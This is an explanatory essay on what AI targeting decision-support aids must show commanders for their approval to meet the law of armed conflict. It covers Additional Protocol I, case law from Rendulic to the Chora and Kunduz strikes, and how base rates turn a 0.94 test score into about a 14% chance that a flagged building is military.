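# What an AI targeting aid must show for a human decision to count in law

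## Targeting aids and the legal judgments left to people

An AI targeting aid is software that uses artificial intelligence to propose targets, estimate harm or suggest attack options, but leaves the decision to attack to people. Military and academic writers usually call it an AI decision-support system, or AI-DSS. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. When people use an aid, the law of armed conflict (also known as international humanitarian law) requires them to check that the target is lawful, keep the danger to civilians as low as they can, and hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. How well they can do this depends in part on what the software shows them.

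"Commander" is shorthand here for anyone who plans or decides on an attack, including the staff who approve targets.

### What an aid takes in and what it puts out

Armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades. The older programs followed fixed rules, so the same input always gave the same output. An officer could, for example, enter fuel and speed and get an aircraft's range. The newer aids use models that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications, phone locations and existing intelligence databases. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these aids by what they produce. Some describe a situation, for instance by putting enemy positions on a map. Some make predictions, such as estimating from a person's contacts whether he belongs to an armed group. Others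 prescribe a weapon or a course of action. Many systems do more than one of these things.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a targeting aid for targets in an area. The aid combines enemy intercepts, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage an attack would cause. A targeting analyst picks one entry and asks for ways to strike it, and the aid pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options using only forces already in the area. The one munition available has a larger blast radius, so the collateral damage estimate changes. An officer, the authorising commander and a military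 lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

People make choices at several points in that sequence, and the commander's approval comes last. By then the aid has ranked some candidates and left others off the list, and an analyst has chosen among the ranked ones. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The commander relies on this earlier work but may see very little of it.

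Public reporting focuses on a few systems. The US Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to process drone video. It combines several data feeds on one display, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses reports that language models, including Claude and Grok, work inside Maven. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days in the war against Iran. Israel's military has used Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people and reportedly scores each from 1 to 100. Ukraine's Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO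 partners, is nearer the descriptive end of the range and gives commanders live maps to help them decide where to attack.

Sources disagree about how much targeting aids shape the decision. The Israeli military said in June 2024 that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, likewise argues that Israeli procedures confine the systems to intelligence gathering and that analysts and legal advisers check the results later. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported use in Gaza that the aids increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. These accounts are less opposed than they seem, because software that nominates a building during intelligence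 gathering has already determined what later reviewers will look at. Their review is useful only if they see more than the nomination.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions that governs international armed conflicts.

Its basic rule is distinction, which means commanders may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52(2), a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A house that a headquarters staff abandoned last month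 may meet neither condition. Even an accurate label such as "command post" is therefore not enough, because the commander also needs to know whether the enemy is still there and how losing the building would affect them.

The Protocol also has rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is doubtful "shall be considered to be a civilian". The rule for objects, in Article 52(3), is narrower because it covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one of them for military purposes, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". Neither article sets a threshold for doubt, as a percentage or otherwise.

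Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) classes such attacks as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching them. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects all count, separately or together. The comparison depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so a strike that unexpectedly kills many people does not automatically break the rule, and a reckless strike may break it even if nobody dies. The Protocol does not set how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so a person with a forecast of deaths must still judge the expected advantage and whether the harm would be excessive.

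Article 57 requires commanders to take precautions to uphold these prohibitions. They must take "constant care" to spare civilians and "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack they expect to bring "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects". They must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after approving an attack, commanders must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

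Much then depends on the meaning of "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. Queguiner notes in a study of Article 57 that treaties on particular weapons also impose precautions. One of them, the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, supplies the usual definition of feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military. What is feasible therefore varies with the means at hand. A patrol under fire can check less than a headquarters planning a strike for the next day. By the same reasoning, if a commander could find out the age of an image by opening a menu, doing so is feasible.

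The contested question is how far a lack of time excuses limited checking. When the U.S. Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, it stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, insists that a party which deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The Manual's position is persuasive when the enemy sets the pace, but Human Rights Watch's is persuasive when an armed force has set its own. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that this distinction will blur in practice, arguing that once a high tempo becomes routine, it may quietly lower the standard of what counts as a feasible precaution.

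The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020) describes the ban on disproportionate attacks as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". A commander who has done every check that conditions allowed may therefore still have to refuse the attack.

### States outside the Protocol

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. So the United States and Israel, two of the states whose targeting aids attract the most attention, are not parties to the treaty.

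Customary international law fills most of the gap left by treaties, because it applies whether or not a state has ratified the matching treaty. It consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding. A large ICRC study of these rules, summarised by Henckaerts (2005), found that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions bind the parties in both international and internal conflicts.

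| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule in the ICRC study | Limited to what is feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only fighters and military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2), 52 | 1 and 7 | No |
| Treat doubtful cases as civilian | Articles 50(1), 52(3) | No separate rule | No |
| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Yes |
| Choose means and methods that minimise harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Yes |
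| Assess whether harm would be excessive | Implied by Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | 18 | Yes, in custom |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | No |
| Cancel or suspend when the facts require it | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Only in custom |
| Choose the less dangerous of similar targets | Article 57(3) | 21 (only "arguably" in internal conflicts) | Applies when a choice is possible |

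Rule 18 matters for targeting aids because it states explicitly a duty that the treaty only implies, to assess the expected harm before deciding. The lack of a rule on doubt also matters. Earlier text of the US manual argued against presuming civilian status because fighters might exploit the presumption and put civilians at greater risk. The 2023 revision, which the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information "indicates" that they are military objectives. The United States has objected to the method of the ICRC study, but its own manual recognises an obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets, so the disagreement is more about how far that duty extends than whether it exists.

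### When approval amounts to a judgment

None of these provisions mentions software, and no treaty uses the phrase "legally meaningful judgment". Here it means that the person has the facts needed to apply the rule, can reach a different answer from the aid, and leaves a decision that others can review. The first two conditions follow fairly directly from Article 57, since nobody can verify a target they know nothing about, or fulfil a duty to cancel an attack without a real power to cancel it. The case for reviewability is weaker because Article 57 does not require a record. It rests instead on states' duty to investigate war crimes, which Henckaerts notes, since investigators cannot judge a commander's decision without finding out what the commander knew.

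The nearest official wording is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its call for training that equips personnel to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about military AI. The declaration is not binding, and that passage on training does not specify what a system should show its users.

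The declaration also names automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on the machine's bad advice. An officer makes an error of omission by overlooking a school because the aid didn't mark it, and an error of commission by bombing the school because the aid marked it as a barracks.

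Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

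Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without weighing them. It often accompanies automation bias but can occur without it. An officer facing a long queue may approve everything despite having little faith in the aid. Woodcock and Dorsey see operators moving towards "ratifying outputs rather than independently interrogating underlying intelligence". Kahn and colleagues adopt a definition of decision support that assumes a human expert can accept or reject each suggestion. Experts nearly always have that power formally, but they have little basis for rejecting a suggestion when they have no other information.

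### One flagged building

In an invented example, a town has 20,000 buildings, of which 200 (1%) are in military use. An aid flags one building as a command post. The commander's screen shows only "0.94" and "3 civilian deaths expected". It doesn't show what the 0.94 measures or how the aid estimated the deaths.

The commander cannot tell what the aid's score of 0.94 means. It could be the probability that the building is a command post, the probability that it has some military use, or only a measure of how closely the building resembles the command posts in the aid's training data. The commander also does not know how often the aid has been right about buildings with that score. The aid does not show the building's ordinary function either. If the building is normally a house or a school, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the commander to presume, in case of doubt, that it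 is not being used to support military action. The flag may rest on this morning's drone video or on a database entry several years old, and two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same informant.

The forecast of three deaths may be an average across many possible outcomes, some of them far worse, or it may be the single most likely result. It presumably assumes a particular weapon and a particular hour, but the screen shows neither. The screen also omits injuries and damage to neighbouring buildings, which count in law too. It gives no information about the military side of the comparison, such as which forces the post directs or how quickly the enemy could replace it, so even a perfect forecast of the deaths would not let the commander decide whether they were excessive.

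The screen also doesn't show whether a smaller munition would do, whether the building empties at night, whether another target would bring a similar advantage at less risk, or what the commander would lose by waiting a day. It doesn't show the reason for the flag or the conditions in which the aid tends to go wrong. The commander could ask for all of this, and an analyst might find some of it in minutes. A commander who approves the strike without asking may have broken the law, depending on what courts expect a reasonable person in that position to find out first.

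## What courts expect a reasonable commander to know

The leading decisions on what a commander must know before attacking concern events between 1944 and 2009, and none involved an AI aid. They include rulings by criminal tribunals, which decide whether to punish a person and generally need proof of intent or recklessness, and by civil courts, which may only have to decide whether a state must pay compensation. A commander can therefore avoid conviction for an attack that the state had no right to carry out.

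### An honest mistake in Finnmark

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic and other German generals in the Hostages case. In late 1944, Rendulic was withdrawing his army from Finland into northern Norway, with Soviet troops behind him. To hinder them, he removed the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and had his troops destroy its houses, bridges, harbours and communication lines. The Soviet army did not follow up the retreat as he had expected. Prosecutors charged him with wanton destruction.

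According to the judgment reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), Rendulic knew that the Soviets had two or three land routes open to them and ships for a landing behind his lines. He knew little about their intentions, and extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the danger had not existed. They still acquitted him of the destruction charge, because they felt bound to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and thought he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

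The tribunal behind what lawyers now call the "Rendulic rule" expected more than honesty from a commander. The rule protected a decision made "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", so a general who had weighed nothing could not have relied on it. The reason for Rendulic's ignorance also matters. On the tribunal's account, he lacked information because of the weather and the dark, not because his own headquarters kept it from him. A later chapter on the case, *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, concludes that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. It also notes that another tribunal had already found Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty on the same facts. The acquittal is therefore an unreliable guide to what happened in Finnmark, although later courts have kept its rule against judging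 commanders with hindsight.

Elsewhere in the same judgment the tribunal was much stricter about claims of ignorance. Generals who had commanded occupied territory in south-eastern Europe claimed not to know of killings and deportations that their own units had reported to headquarters. The tribunal held that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters for his benefit. It also held that he breached his duty if he did not demand fuller reports when those he received were inadequate "on their face". Those reports concerned crimes against people under the generals' authority, so the passage does not settle what an attacker must read about a target. But the judges who acquitted Rendulic did not limit a commander's knowledge to what he had chosen to read.

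### Reasonable use of what is available

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave the standard its modern wording in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose corps had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges ask whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties (trial judgment, paragraph 58, reproduced in the ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*).

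A commander who sincerely expects no civilian deaths fails the reasonable-commander test if a reasonable person would have read an available report and expected many. The ICTY still excluded hindsight. According to its summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges cited Germany's declaration that a commander's decision must be judged on "all information available to him at the relevant time". They applied this standard to a shelling in which half the victims were soldiers, and found that the attackers clearly had reason, when planning it, to expect excessive harm to civilians.

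To secure a conviction when a victim's status was doubtful, though, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. Recklessness was enough for guilt, but negligence was not. An officer who carelessly overlooks a fact about a building may therefore have failed to verify the target but not committed this crime.

The judges in Rendulic and Galić said little about how an armed force should organise its information, but a committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor addressed the subject in a 2000 report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Paragraph 29 of the report, which the ICTY published, states that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify them. The committee left commanders and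 aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. It added that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. The report is advice, not a judgment, and the committee relied mostly on public documents because NATO answered its specific questions only in general terms.

The committee's account of the strike on the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, shows how a review process can miss an error. American intelligence had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. An officer located that building with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and none of the databases held the embassy's correct address. Reviewers checked the coordinates against information that an analyst had entered in the database for the same target, so the check was circular and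 could not expose the mistake. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong, but the warning never reached the managers who could have stopped the strike.

The committee advised against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, nor senior leaders for being given wrong information by another agency. The United States accepted responsibility as a state and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

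### The compound at Chora

The closest judicial examination of what a force knew about a single building comes from a civil case in the Hague District Court (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state over the bombing of a *quala*, a walled residential compound, in Afghanistan's Chora valley. Dutch forces had numbered the compound 4131. F-16s bombed it at 03:10, 03:32 and 03:43 on 17 June 2007. A Dutch damage form from twelve days later lists 18 reported deaths in four families, while Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) counts at least 11.

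A large Taliban force attacked on the morning of 16 June and pushed the international troops back into about four square kilometres around their base. The fighting eased at about half past six that evening. By eight the Dutch commander had decided to hold Chora, and he asked for aircraft to strike Taliban targets identified earlier, including some that his troops could no longer observe directly. The court accepted that the circumstances were extreme. It asked whether a reasonable commander could have decided on the attack with the information he had at the time, and said it would not judge with hindsight.

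All the specific evidence that the State could offer about enemy activity near the compound dated from the day before.

| Time on 16 June | What Dutch forces reported | Time before the first bomb | Logged? | Weight the court gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 06:50 to 07:00 | Enemy units in the area around the compound, exact position unclear | About 20 hours | Yes | Relevant but insufficient |
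| Around noon | Fire from the south or south-west, about 300 metres from a platoon | About 15 hours | No | Relevant but insufficient |
| Just before 17:00 | Mortar fire from a point about 800 metres west of the compound | About 10 hours | Yes | None |
| Around 17:30 | Suspected fighters in the riverbed, about 400 metres east of it | About 9½ hours | No | None |

The noon report was the State's best evidence, since the compound lay about 300 metres south of the platoon. The court still found that fire from the neighbourhood did not prove fire from the compound, because the Taliban were on the move and their route passed the compound. One of the plaintiffs had told a journalist that fighters stayed there only a few minutes. The court also found that the incidents 20 and 15 hours earlier were not recent enough ("te weinig recent"), and saw no sign that anyone had since verified that the compound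 was a fighting position. (The English translation in Bamnios, in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, reverses the meaning to "too recent".) Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* places enemy units in the compound itself 20 hours before the bombing, but the judgment places them only in the surrounding area.

At the hearing the State conceded that these observations could not justify the strike without more recent information. It argued that such information must have existed, perhaps intelligence that members of the Taliban command were inside. Airwars reports that the officer in charge of fire support told the court new information had come in late that night, and that nobody would have bombed the compound on information more than twelve hours old. The logbooks did not record any such information. The State did not assert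 that the intelligence had definitely existed, could not say when it had arrived, and did not plead that secrecy prevented it from saying more. The air controller on the ground reported the source of the target as "By own troops in front", which fitted the morning's observations better than late intelligence. In the court's view, a state that deliberately bombs a residential compound must be able to explain why it took the compound for a military objective.

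That controller had also given a "positive identification" shortly before the bombing. The court found that this meant only that the compound in the pilot's sights was the one already on the target list. Nobody had checked again whether the target was military. A label such as "confirmed" on an aid's screen could similarly mislead a commander into thinking that someone had.

The Dutch forces knew that civilians lived in the compound and did not assume that they had all left. They had asked local authorities to move people east of a grid line, but the compound stood roughly on that line, so it was unclear whether the warning applied to its residents.

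The judgment is narrower than some reactions to it suggest. The plaintiffs bore the burden of proof, but the State had to give a reasoned answer to their claim. Its answer was too thin, so the court had to assume that a reasonable commander would not have had enough grounds. The court did not find that the compound was civilian or that the commander had in fact lacked sufficient information, and it expressly offered no opinion on whether anyone had committed a war crime. The State did not appeal. In a letter to parliament, the defence minister gave as the decisive reason that the ministry had nothing further to support the target's military status (Ministerie van Defensie, 2023).

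Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, objects in the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) that the court put a heavy burden on states to record and preserve information in combat without specifying which information. He also thinks the court's reasoning concerns precautions more than distinction, the rule it formally relied on. If the real failure was in verifying the target, the lesson is that a commander who identifies a target and strikes it many hours later has to check it again, at least when the fighting has eased enough to allow it.

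### One informant at Kunduz

A German colonel's decision to order an air strike in Afghanistan survived review. *Hanan v Germany and the extraterritorial application of the ECHR* (Kuplewatzky, 2021) recounts that on 3 September 2009 Afghan insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which then became stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River. Colonel Klein, relying largely on one informant, believed that only insurgents were at the scene and ordered the strike in the early hours of the next day. Two sons of Abdul Hanan were among the dead.

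Germany's federal prosecutor, the Generalbundesanwalt, closed the criminal case in *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010). In a press release, the prosecutor explained that Klein and a sergeant had deliberated for about an hour and a half and had discussed whether civilians were present. They had used every means of checking available to them in that military situation, had found no sign of civilians, and had kept updating their assessment. They could therefore assume that only insurgents were there.

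The prosecutor therefore judged Klein by what he could discover from his command post in those ninety minutes, not by what someone standing on the sandbank would have seen. Relying on a single informant did not make him a criminal. The prosecutor could decide what Klein had believed without resolving whether a better organised force would have had a second source.

The later rulings did not resolve it either. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Not prosecuting a Colonel and a Master Sergeant of the Bundeswehr* (2015) found no constitutional fault in ending the investigation. Hanan then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated the deaths effectively, as the ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* records. The judges unanimously found no violation of the right to life, according to the court's press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff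 waren ausreichend* (2021). Lawyers overstate *Hanan* when they cite it as approval of the strike itself.

### From available information to disclosure

The cases support an argument that armed forces must let commanders see more than a score:

1. The law judges commanders on the information available when they decided.
2. Available information includes what they could feasibly have obtained, even if they never saw it.
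3. Data stored in an armed force's own targeting aid are available at least to that force.
4. So if the screen leaves out a stored fact on which the legal decision turns, either the commander acted unreasonably by not obtaining it, or the commander had no way to obtain it and the fault lies with those who built and fielded the aid.

Hardly anyone disputes that courts must judge a commander by the information of the time. Galić's "reasonable use" and the Hostages tribunal's refusal to excuse unread reports give good support to the claim that this includes available information the commander did not see. The Kunduz prosecutor also checked whether the officers had used every means open to them. The Hague court considered only information that the commander "had at his disposal". Reading that phrase to mean only what had reached him would undermine the duty to do everything feasible to verify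 a target, because a commander could then narrow the duty by looking at less.

The standard is harder to apply to stored data. *Honest Errors?* (2021), the Swedish Defence University's announcement of a 2021 conference on the Rendulic case, asks what it means for information to be reasonably available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise". The cases do not answer this directly. An aid may contain millions of phone locations that no person could read before an attack, and it may draw on a secret source that a junior officer has no clearance to see. It would be odd to call either of these available to that officer. It is easier to call the date of an image available, or a register entry showing that a building is a school, because software can display each in a line that an officer can understand in seconds.

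If nobody has tested how often buildings scored 0.94 turn out to be command posts, the aid has no such figure to display, and nobody can argue that it was withheld. Paragraph 29 of the NATO committee's report still applies, because it calls for an effective system for gathering information, and a system that collects information without evaluating it is hardly effective. The duty here is to find out such facts before relying on the aid, and it rests on weaker authority because the report is advisory.

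Suppose, in the invented example of the flagged building, that the aid's database records the last sign of military activity there as 20 hours ago, but the screen shows only the score and the forecast of deaths. If the commander had time to open the record and could have done so with two clicks, approving the strike without looking is hard to call a reasonable use of available information. If the software offers no way to open the record and no analyst can retrieve it, the commander has a better defence. That defence is still incomplete, because the screen visibly lacks a date and the Hostages tribunal expected generals to notice when a report was inadequate on its face. A reassuring label on the screen, such as "confirmed" or "current", would strengthen the defence because it gives the commander less reason to ask how old the information is.

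The cases are less helpful on what happens when fault shifts to the people behind the aid. In Belgrade, the bad information passed through several offices, and the committee recommended no charges. In Chora, the court held the State liable without blaming any individual. Both outcomes suggest that the state pays when its information system fails. Neither suggests that a software designer or procurement officer would be personally responsible for a missing date, and the separate rules on criminal liability make that difficult.

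### Three objections

No treaty or judgment prescribes an interface, which limits what the cases can prove about screen design. They support a duty to ensure that, before approving an attack, the commander can get the facts the force already has on whether the target is military and whom the attack would harm, in a form they can use in the time they have. A force could meet this duty with a nearly blank screen if an analyst who knows the age and source of every image sits beside the commander. If the force removes the analyst to save time, it has to put the analyst's knowledge on the screen.

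An aid's good record may justify some trust in it, but does not show whether the aid is wrong about a particular building. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to each attack, and the Hague court examined one compound without asking how the rest of the night's bombing had gone. Defenders of a sparse display could make a better case from the NATO committee's remark about success rates, arguing that if an aid is right in a very high percentage of attacks, perhaps the force has done enough and the commander need not see the details. The committee, however, was deciding whether to recommend criminal investigations after a campaign of more than 10,000 strike sorties. A force would also need to have measured the aid's success rate before relying on it.

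A stronger objection is that commanders have always based decisions on staff summaries. If relying on a captain's one-page brief is lawful, it seems arbitrary to demand more from software. The embassy and Kunduz cases both support this objection. In the embassy case, the committee did not blame leaders for trusting another agency's work.

A commander can question the officer who wrote a staff summary, for example by asking how old a photograph is, and a good officer will mention the school next door without being asked. The duty to demand a fuller report, which the Hostages tribunal placed on commanders, makes sense only if somebody can supply one. The comparison with staff work therefore supports a modest requirement that a commander be able to question the aid's recommendation at least as well as a staff officer's. Human staff sometimes fail at this, as they did in Belgrade, where an officer's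 doubt was lost on its way up the chain of command. That is a reason to give doubts a reliable route to the commander, whether a person or an AI produced the summary.

In principle, the argument for disclosure does not depend on how an attack turned out, so it should survive the last objection, that it relies on hindsight. Just Security reports that some Dutch military personnel made this objection to the Chora judgment, saying that courts do not appreciate the time pressure and complexity of combat. But whether a record was in the aid at 03:00 does not depend on whether the bomb then killed soldiers or children. The Rendulic rule also does not protect every kind of ignorance. Rendulic could not control the Arctic winter, whereas an armed force chooses what its software displays. Human Rights Watch's point about self-imposed haste applies here too, since a force should not be able to excuse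 its commander's ignorance by blaming a display it designed.

After a strike goes wrong, investigators know which of a thousand stored items mattered, and that item will look far more conspicuous than it could have at the time. A force can guard against this by listing, before it fields an aid, the facts a commander needs for each type of target, such as the date of the last military activity and the building's ordinary use, and then providing them every time. Investigators could then ask whether the commander received and considered those facts, rather than search the database for a missed clue.

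## Confidence scores, error rates and doubt about the target

The commander in the invented example sees only that the aid has flagged a building as a command post with a score of 0.94. The score may mean a 94% chance that the flag is right, which is the natural reading, or it may be a place in a ranking or a result from the aid's testing. If it is a test result, the chance that the building is in military use could be about 14%.

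### What a score can mean

Many models give each building a score that rises with its resemblance to the military buildings in their training data. An analyst can use the scores to rank buildings and look at the highest first, but a score need not correspond to any probability. If the designers squared every score, 0.94 would become about 0.88 and the order of the buildings would stay the same.

A score can be a calibrated probability, which means that the stated confidence matches the share of cases that prove right. If a well-calibrated aid scores 100 buildings at 0.94, about 94 of them are military. A commander can treat this kind of score as a measure of doubt about the building.

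The figure may also describe the aid rather than the building. Developers usually test a model on examples with known answers and report the share it got right. If 0.94 is that share, every building on the list gets the same 0.94, whether it is an obvious headquarters or a borderline case.

The commander needs to know which kind of score it is, because a ranking can help decide which building to investigate first but not whether the evidence is strong enough to attack. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that showing a likelihood could make targeting more transparent, but only if the analyst and the commander understand how the model arrived at both the target and the certainty. It adds that other intelligence should back up the identification unless the certainty is close to 100%.

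Military writers are starting to propose procedures for this. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model recommends with "Confidence point nine four". Its author suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and a flag for the data's origin, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. That would make it harder to approve a strike by reflex. The commander would still not know what the 0.94 measures, so the operator would have to read that out too.

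### From 94% in testing to 14% in the town

Suppose the 0.94 comes from testing. To work out how far to trust a flag, the commander needs three quantities. The detection rate is the share of military buildings that the aid flags. The false-positive rate is the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all buildings that really are military. Together they give the share of flags that are right:

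share of flags that are right = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

In the invented example, the aid detects 94% of military buildings and wrongly flags 6% of the others. Its developers tested it on equal numbers of each. The town has 20,000 buildings, and 200 of them are military.

| Where the aid is used | Military buildings | Civilian buildings | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
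|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 94% |
| Town, 6% false-positive rate | 200 | 19,800 | 188 | 1,188 | 14% |
| Town, 0.1% false-positive rate | 200 | 19,800 | 188 | about 20 | 90% |

The aid has the same error rates in the town as in the test, but most of its flags in the town are wrong because civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 99 to 1. Even a small error rate on civilian buildings produces more false flags than there are real targets. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the aid found all 200 military buildings, only 14% of its flags would be right. For 94% of its flags to be right, as in the test, it could wrongly flag no more than 12 of the town's 19,800 civilian buildings, a false-positive rate of about 0.06%.

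The same arithmetic affects a score that was properly calibrated on the test set. Among test buildings scored at 0.94, there were 94 military buildings for every 6 civilian ones. The test set had equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, but the town has 99 civilian buildings for each military one. In the town, there would therefore be 594 civilian buildings for every 94 military ones with that score, so a building scored at 0.94 again has about a 14% chance of being military. Calibration holds only where military buildings are about as common as they were in the data used to calibrate the score, unless the designers correct for the difference.

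The share of flags that are right also depends on how widely the aid searches. If analysts first narrowed the search to an area where one building in five was military, 80% of the same aid's flags would be right. In a real war, nobody knows the base rate exactly. The share of right flags across the town would fall to 7% if it had 100 military buildings instead of 200, and rise to 24% if it had 400. A display that reflected this uncertainty would give a range and state the assumption behind it.

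Lawyers and engineers can easily misunderstand each other because "rate of false positives" has two meanings. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines it as the rate at which a method wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, but in his worked examples he uses it for the share of flagged people who are not targets. For the town, the first figure is 6% and the second is 86%. A commander who is correctly told "six percent false positives" may therefore think that six flags in a hundred are wrong, when 86 are.

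### Checking scores against what happened

An armed force can check calibration from past recommendations. It collects the scores the aid gave, sorts them into narrow bands, and finds out what each building was. If 200 past buildings had scores of about 0.94 and 188 of them proved to be military, operators can read a score of 0.94 as a 94% chance that a building is military. If only 120 did, a score of 0.94 means 60% in practice, and the screen should show 60%.

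To measure how often the aid's recommendations are right, the force has to include those that analysts rejected, since the ones they approved will be right more often than the aid's raw output. It also needs enough cases, because even if all of the last 20 recommendations proved right, the true share could plausibly be as low as 86%. Results from one city or model version may not hold for another. To learn the detection and false-positive rates, someone must also examine buildings that the aid did not flag, which a force busy with a long list of targets has little reason to do.

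Outcomes are hard to confirm in war. An attacker often does not control the ground afterwards, and a bomb may destroy the evidence of what a building was. If the attacker never strikes the building, it may never find out what it was. Institutions can make the shortage of confirmed outcomes worse by failing to record mistaken strikes, and unrecorded mistakes cannot be used to correct an aid. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon report found that the department's centre for protecting civilians had let most of its employees go and given up a database of records while building an AI assistant to speed up its work. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

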